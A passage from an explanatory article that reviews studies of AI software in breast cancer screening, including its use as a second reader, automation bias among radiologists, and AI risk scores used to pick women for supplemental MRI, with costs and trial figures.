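AI-STREAM is more relevant to the January headline because it used Lunit's program. Radiologists at six South Korean academic hospitals read the mammograms of 24,543 women aged 40 and over, and the researchers compared their results with and without the software. AuntMinnie's *Lunit highlights Insight MMG clinical results* reports that the software raised the detection rate by 13.8%, from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000 women, which is about 17 more cancers among all the women screened. The share of women recalled did not change significantly.

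General radiologists, who do not specialise in breast imaging, gained more from the software. Their detection rate rose from 3.87 to 4.89 per 1,000, which was still slightly below the study's main rate without software.

These figures are compatible with the software missing 10.1% of the cancers when working alone, because a radiologist using it can still find cancers it leaves unmarked. To help, the software only has to mark cancers the radiologist would otherwise miss. But AI-STREAM was not a randomised trial, and a higher detection rate does not show whether the extra diagnoses helped the women, for the same reasons as in MASAI.

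A much larger German study also found more cancers with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women. Radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 without it, and recalls did not increase. This study was not randomised either, so differences between the women or the radiologists in the two groups could have affected the comparison.

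### Google's system and the extra arbitration

Two linked British studies from March 2026 tested Google's mammography system as a replacement for the second reader. Google employs some of the researchers on both studies. In the first, Kelly and colleagues ran the system on old mammograms from 115,973 women in five National Health Service (NHS) screening services and followed the women's records for 39 months.

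The system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the researchers also counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later, including at the next screening. Some of these cancers may not have been visible on the first mammogram. The system's specificity was slightly lower than the first reader's, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

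Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second human reader with the system. Before arbitration, the system and the first reader together flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had flagged. Only the second reader had caught those 40, because the first reader overlooked them and the software scored them too low. Kelly and colleagues classed 35 of the 40 as high-risk cancers.

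The replacement also moved some work to arbitration. Ordinary human readings fell by 46.4%, but arbitrations rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The researchers counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings and calculated a net saving of 32.1% in reader time.

#### What the arbitrators did with the alarms

A simulation can't show how people would respond to the software's alarms. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases from two London screening centres, working in pairs as they would in a clinic. The cases came from 45,602 women, and the results did not affect the women's care.

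| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations at centre 1 | 891 | 2,158 |
| Arbitrations at centre 2 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration, of 136 | 21 | 44 |
| Interval cancers still flagged after arbitration | 8 | 12 |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The amount of extra arbitration depended heavily on each centre's rules. Arbitrations rose by 142% at Centre 1, which arbitrated only disagreements, but by only 22% at Centre 2, which already arbitrated every recall.

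Arbitration removed most of the software's advantage. Before it, one human reader and the software had flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, more than twice as many as two human readers. After it, the totals were 12 for the reader with software and 8 for the two readers. The final sensitivity and specificity met the test for non-inferiority, so the software could replace a reader without a large loss of accuracy. But the combination found hardly any more cancers than two human readers. Digital Health's headline, *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, fits the software's results alone much better than the results of the whole process.

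The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer, including 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancers doctors found at the next screening. Some of these decisions are easier to defend because the software had marked the wrong place, as it did for 36 of the 84 women for whom experts had recorded the cancer's location. For another 24, the arbitrators overruled the software even though it had marked only the cancer. They said earlier mammograms had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases that had them.

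The arbitrators also had good reason to be sceptical, because most of the software's alarms were false. Before arbitration, the human reader and the software together wrongly flagged nearly 12% of the women without cancer (a specificity of 88.2%). Arbitration cut this to about 3%. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations of the software's alarms could help readers recognise which alarms are correct.

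#### A trial run in 2023

Kelly and colleagues also ran the system on newly taken mammograms at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, using a threshold based on images from 2016. The first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to raise the threshold after about two weeks. A clinic that adopts such a system has to check the threshold on its own patients and keep checking it.

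The AI's reported speed advantage in this trial run is misleading. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* compares 17.7 minutes for the AI to complete a read with 2.08 days for the first human reader. Both figures measure the time from the screening appointment to the finished reading, and a mammogram spends most of the 2.08 days waiting for a radiologist. According to the GEMINI paper, a person takes an average of 59 seconds to read one.

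### Cancers that radiologists had missed

The January headline reported that AI missed nearly a third of cancers, but AI can also catch cancers that radiologists miss. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* covers a study in which software marked 73 of 224 interval cancers, or 32.6%, on 3D mammograms that radiologists had called negative.

Neither figure shows whether software or radiologists are better. The researchers chose the 224 cancers because radiologists had missed them, so software that marked even one would have beaten the radiologists' detection rate of zero. A fair comparison would also have to include the cancers that the radiologists found and the software missed.

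The share that software can find also varies between studies, from about 5% to 78% in a 2026 review from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Much of this variation probably comes from differences in thresholds and in what counts as a detection. For example, Google's system flagged 25.0% of interval cancers in the larger British study, but it marked the exact tumour in only 58.1% of those cases. Counting only correctly located tumours would lower the rate to about 15%.

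The UCLA review also warns that finding a cancer in hindsight does not prove that the woman would have been diagnosed earlier. The London arbitration study supports this warning, since its readers dismissed most of the alarms about interval cancers. Even when a reader recalls a woman, further tests have to find the tumour. The 73 cancers are best understood as an upper limit on how many women this software could have helped at the threshold the researchers used.

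### When readers trust a low score

Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and trust the software too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A radiologist who sees a low score may search the image less carefully and overlook a cancer they would otherwise have noticed. If that happens often, using the software as an aid will protect women from its misses less well than the table of uses suggests.

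Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms both with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten readers. The researchers also put far more AI errors in the test set than occur in practice. At the rate in AI-STREAM, a radiologist would see a cancer of this kind only about once in 1,600 mammograms. That rarity limits the total harm but could also strengthen the bias, since a reader who sees hundreds of correct low scores in a row has little reason to doubt the next one.

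An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, tested a different kind of wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected very experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

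In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Double reading may therefore have a similar weakness when the second reader can see the first reader's opinion.

#### Software as the first reader

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and randomly gave each of four second readers the annotations of either a commercial AI program or a radiologist. For a random half of the cases, the second readers also knew which of the two had made the annotations.

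At first sight, the results contradict the idea of automation bias. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling readers where the opinion came from also raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

However, most of the AI errors the radiologists corrected were false alarms. Dismissing a mark on harmless tissue is easier than finding an unmarked tumour, because the mark shows the reader where to look. When the first reader, whether AI or human, missed a cancer, the second reader found it in only 20 of 52 readings.

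The sensitivity after the second reading is more worrying. It was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a person had, although the AI and the human first readers had found similar shares of the cancers on their own (83.6% and 84.3%). Second readers therefore seem to have added much less after the AI, possibly because they trusted the images it had left unmarked, or because the cancers it missed were harder to see. The study was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

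MASAI is more informative about the overall effect in practice because its radiologists used the software in routine screening, so its results already include any automation bias. Sensitivity was still higher with AI support. Some readers may have overlooked cancers because of a low score, but in that programme the software helped them find more cancers than any such bias made them miss. This may not hold in a clinic with another program, a different threshold or only one reader per mammogram.

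## Who should get an MRI scan after a negative mammogram

EMJ called DWI a possible "safety net" for cancers that AI misses on a mammogram. The researchers knew that all 414 women in the study had cancer, so they could tell which mammograms the AI had got wrong. Staff at a screening clinic don't know which negative results are wrong, so they need a rule for choosing whom to scan.

### Scanning everyone or a few

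In the earlier example of 10,000 women at screening, the software cleared 9,113, of whom 18 had cancer. If DWI found 80% of those cancers, roughly its detection rate in the study, scanning all 9,113 women would reveal 14 or 15 extra cancers, or one for about every 630 scans.

If radiologists also read the mammograms, this would not necessarily change much. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the rate of interval cancers in Swedish screening at about 0.2%. Among 9,113 women, that would be 18 cancers, the same number as in the example.

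A clinic needs fewer scans per cancer found if it scans a group in which hidden cancers are more common. Suppose a rule picks 8% of the women the software cleared, and that group contains 40% of the hidden cancers. Cancer is then five times as common in the group as among all the cleared women, so finding each extra cancer takes a fifth as many scans. The table also assumes that DWI raises a false alarm in 3% of women without cancer, about the rate per breast that Kim, Shin and colleagues found when radiologists read DWI together with mammograms.

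| Women scanned | Scans | Extra cancers found | Scans per extra cancer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,113 | 9,113 | 14.4 | 633 | 273 |
| 8%, with 20% of the hidden cancers | 729 | 2.9 | 253 | 22 |
| 8%, with 40% of the hidden cancers | 729 | 5.8 | 127 | 22 |

The saving has a price. Even in the last row, about 11 of the 18 women with cancer never get a scan.

In real studies, MRI has needed far fewer scans to find each cancer than in this example. Salim and colleagues cite a study of women at average risk in which MRI found 22.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, or one in every 44 scans. At that rate, scanning the 9,113 women would find about 206 cancers, more than three times as many as the example assumes among all 10,000. Without MRI, many of these tumours would have been found only at a later screening, and some may be overdiagnosed. Needing fewer scans to find each cancer therefore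 does not mean that each scan prevents more harm.

### Choosing by breast density

Breast density is the obvious basis for deciding who gets a scan, because dense tissue hides tumours and women who have it are also more likely to develop cancer. The best-known test of this approach is the Dutch DENSE trial. According to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, the trial offered MRI scans to women aged 50 to 75 who had a negative mammogram and breasts in the densest of four categories.

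In the DENSE trial, MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. Interval cancers were more than 80% less common among women who had the scan than among women who weren't invited. Among all invited women, the reduction was 50%, because many didn't have the scan. DenseBreast-info's *Can Faster Supplemental Screening Reduce Missed Breast Cancers* (2026) puts the uptake at 59%. The 50% figure is a better guide to what a screening programme could achieve by offering MRI.

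### How the AI risk score works

ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, chose women with an AI tool called AISmartDensity instead. The tool estimates the risk that a woman with a negative mammogram has an undetected cancer. It combines three neural-network models:

| Model | What it estimates | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Whether a woman will develop cancer within five years | Mammograms of women without cancer at the time |
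| Masking | How easily a tumour could go unseen | Normal mammograms that radiologists had ranked by difficulty |
| Cancer signs | Whether there is cancer now | Mammograms with cancer and normal mammograms |

The researchers put the three results on a common scale, averaged them and adjusted for age. They also combined the output of their own cancer-signs model with that of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, so they chose women for MRI in this trial partly by using the product in the January report.

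The other two models let the tool flag a woman whose tumour the detection software cannot locate. Her mammogram may show no sign of cancer but show tissue in which radiologists find tumours hard to see. For 16 of the 36 cancers that MRI found in the trial, the risk or masking score was higher than the cancer-signs score. An MRI scan also covers both breasts, so the score does not need to show where the tumour is.

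The women with the highest scores are often not the women with the densest breasts. In the interim figures that Salim and colleagues published, 4,103 women had a "very high" score, but only 682 of them (17%) were in the densest category. Another 3,055 were in the second-densest category. Of the women with the densest breasts, 88% did not have a very high score.

### Who took part in ScreenTrustMRI

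Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every two years. Between April 2021 and April 2023, the researchers ran AISmartDensity on the hospital's mammograms that were negative after double reading. They excluded women with breast implants and women already in a surveillance programme because of their personal or family history.

The interim paper covered 59,354 women, of whom the 4,103 with a very high score (6.9%) were eligible. Because of an error, 282 of them never received an invitation. Of the 3,821 who did, 1,315 agreed to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned 663 to a single extra MRI scan and 652 to no MRI. In the MRI group, 559 women had the scan and 104 did not.

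The scan was contrast-enhanced MRI on a single model of scanner and took 12 minutes. The protocol did not include DWI.

### What the scans found

MRI found cancer in 36 of the 559 women, or 64.4 per 1,000 scans. Most of the cancers were invasive, and three had spread to the lymph nodes. The median size was 13 mm.

Radiologists recalled 95 of the women (17%) for further tests. Of these, 36 had cancer, 35 had a biopsy that found none, and 24 had not had a biopsy when the interim paper came out. If none of those 24 had cancer, the false-alarm rate was 59 out of the 523 women without cancer, or 11%. This is much higher than the 3% in the example. At 11%, scanning all 9,113 women would cause about 1,000 false alarms.

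| | DENSE (density) | ScreenTrustMRI (AI score) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 16.5 | 64.4 |
| Scans per cancer found | 61 | 16 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.4% | 37.9% |
| Women recalled without a cancer diagnosis, per 1,000 scans | 78 | 106 |

Choosing who gets an MRI by AI score led to more false alarms per scan than choosing by breast density, but far fewer per cancer found. The nearly fourfold difference in cancers found is large enough that the AI score is probably the better way to choose. How much better is uncertain, because the two trials took place in different countries, with different ages and screening programmes.

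### The fivefold difference

The main results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted "early detection failures", defined as interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm, or cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. The rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

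Hall gives the lower figure for women who had an MRI scan. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, an article based on the Karolinska Institute's announcement, gives it for women who were offered one. Either way, both rates rest on few failures, about 17 without MRI and 3 with it. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 19 for the ratio. MRI very probably reduced the failures, but "fivefold" is only a rough estimate.

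The definition also seems to favour MRI. About a quarter of the cancers that MRI found measured 17 mm or more, and most were invasive. If the researchers had counted these as failures, the rate in the MRI group would have been well above 4.8 per 1,000. They probably counted only cancers that came to light after the extra scan. In that case, a 20 mm tumour counts as a failure if the next mammogram finds it but not if MRI does. This is partly reasonable, since MRI found the tumour sooner, but part of the difference between the groups then comes from how the researchers counted.

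This objection applies less to interval cancers, because they surface between screenings whatever their size. According to Hall, MRI reduced them by 19.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. Most of the failures that MRI prevented were therefore interval cancers.

At a difference of 21.3 failures per 1,000, about 47 women needed MRI to prevent one failure. That is three times the 16 scans needed to find one cancer, presumably because many of the cancers MRI found would still have been small at the next mammogram.

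#### Cancers outside the high-risk group

Gudmundsson reports 4,555 high-risk women out of 59,810 (7.6%) in the final analysis, slightly more than in the interim paper. Among women the tool rated low-risk, who were not part of the randomised comparison, just under 3 per 1,000 had an early detection failure.

The low-risk group is twelve times as large as the high-risk group, so even a low rate produces many failures. If it includes everyone outside the high-risk group, it would have about 166 failures. The high-risk group would have about 119 without MRI, assuming the women in the trial were typical of that group. The score would then have placed about 42% of the failures in 7.6% of the women. This is close to the last row of the earlier table, and in that example it would take about 115 scans to find each extra cancer.

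Salim and colleagues had made a more optimistic estimate in 2024, that the 36 cancers equalled 63% of those expected to surface by the next screening in the whole population the scanned women came from. That estimate assumes that all 36 would have surfaced by then, which is unlikely.

The benefit would be even smaller because some women would decline the scan. Only about a third of the invited women joined the trial, although more might accept a definite offer of MRI than a 50% chance of one.

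#### Deaths and overdiagnosis

Gudmundsson reports that the researchers want longer follow-up to see whether earlier detection reduces deaths. Finding more early cancers does not guarantee fewer deaths. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) covers a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer.

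In a trial of women with dense breasts, a shortened MRI examination found three times as many invasive cancers as automated ultrasound, and the tumours were half the size (*Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques*, 2025). The trial did not estimate overdiagnosis.

### Where a risk score can fail

Some cancers don't show up on a mammogram and grow in breasts that look neither risky nor hard to read. A score based on the mammogram can't identify these cases.

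Two studies of other AI tools show how often interval cancers score low. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women who had had breast surgery or had a marker clip left in the breast after a biopsy. The tool gave 8 of the 18 interval cancers a low score, 9 an intermediate score and 1 a high score. Sending only women with high scores to MRI would have missed the other 17. Supplemental MRI found 9 of the 18, but those women had it because they were already in high-risk surveillance.

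In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the tool marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. The wrong marks would hardly help a radiologist find the tumour on the mammogram. The scores could still help to choose women for MRI, since all 11 women scored at least 8 out of 10. But a cut-off score of 8 would probably send far more than 8% of women for a scan.

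Most women with high scores do not have cancer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* covers 129,385 Norwegian examinations, with 947 screen-detected or interval cancers. The top 5% of scores would include about 6,470 examinations, so even if all 947 cancers were among them, at least 85% of those examinations would be of women without a cancer in that screening round.

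AISmartDensity may also work less well on other manufacturers' mammography machines, because the researchers trained it only on images from Hologic machines. Medical Insider, a Russian medical news site, points out that the trial took place at one hospital and that two of its authors co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging. A test by independent researchers on other equipment would make the result much more convincing. AISmartDensity still has no regulatory approval for clinical use.

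Other tools may also be able to select women for MRI. AuntMinnie's *Using AI with mammography can help select women for breast MRI* reports that a commercial system identified Dutch women at intermediate risk who would benefit from MRI, including some whose cancers were not visible on mammograms. In the United States, *AI (Mirai)-guided supplemental MRI to find breast cancer in women* describes a planned study of about 400 women whom the Mirai model rates as high-risk. All of them will be offered MRI, so the study can count the cancers found but cannot show how many late diagnoses the scans prevent.

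A cheaper option is to have radiologists look again at the mammograms with the highest scores. Salim and colleagues noticed faint signs of cancer, in hindsight, on some of the mammograms in their trial and planned a study of this approach. A second look would not help with occult cancers.

### Would contrast-free MRI do as well?

DENSE and ScreenTrustMRI both used contrast-enhanced MRI, so neither shows that DWI would catch cancers that mammograms miss. Most of the evidence for DWI comes from women who already had a cancer diagnosis. That evidence cannot replace a screening trial, but it suggests that one is worth running.

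If DWI had found 80% of the 36 cancers in ScreenTrustMRI, it would have detected about 52 per 1,000 scans, still three times the rate in DENSE. This is a rough guess, and the true figure could well be lower, because a quarter of the tumours were 8 mm or smaller and DWI is weakest on tumours under 1 cm. Clinics whose scanners produce coarser images might find even fewer. Choosing the right women may therefore matter more than choosing the best type of MRI, at least for the number of cancers found per scan.

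### Cost, scanner time and guidelines

Salim and colleagues assumed that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram. If mammography finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, each cancer takes 200 mammograms. The 61 scans per cancer in DENSE would cost as much as 610 mammograms, about three times as much per cancer. The 16 scans in ScreenTrustMRI would cost as much as 160, slightly less than ordinary screening. Scanning everyone in the example, at 633 scans per extra cancer, would cost over 30 times as much as ordinary screening per cancer. Even if leaving out the contrast agent halved the price of a scan, the cost would still be about 16 times as high. (None of these figures include biopsies or other follow-up.)

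Cost per cancer is a crude measure, since it treats a harmless tumour and a deadly one as equal. Health economists prefer cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. An analysis based on DENSE estimated that MRI every three years costs €37,181 per QALY in women with extremely dense breasts. Salim and colleagues expect selection by AI to cost much less per QALY, but the final results do not establish this, and Gudmundsson reports that the researchers still want to study cost-effectiveness.

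Scanners and trained staff are also in short supply. At 12 minutes each, scans for all 9,113 women in the example would take about 1,800 hours, compared with 146 hours for the 729 women in the selected group. With the DWI scan from the Yangsan study, which took 5 minutes 20 seconds, scanning everyone would still take about 810 hours. Staff also need time to position each woman for either scan.

International recommendations suggest combining MRI with mammography for women whose lifetime risk of breast cancer is at least 20%, according to RSNA's *AI Has Potential to Flag Mammograms for Supplemental MRI* (2025). In 2022, the European Society of Breast Imaging extended its MRI recommendation to women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts. It advised a scan at least every four years, and preferably every two to three, or another supplemental test where MRI is not available. As of 2024, however,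 no national screening programme had included MRI for this group, according to Salim and colleagues, who attribute this to cost.

The main trial evidence for scanning women with dense breasts comes from contrast-enhanced MRI, so these recommendations are not an endorsement of contrast-free MRI. Researchers are looking for quicker methods, and DenseBreast-info reports that DENSE-2, a successor to DENSE, began in November 2024.
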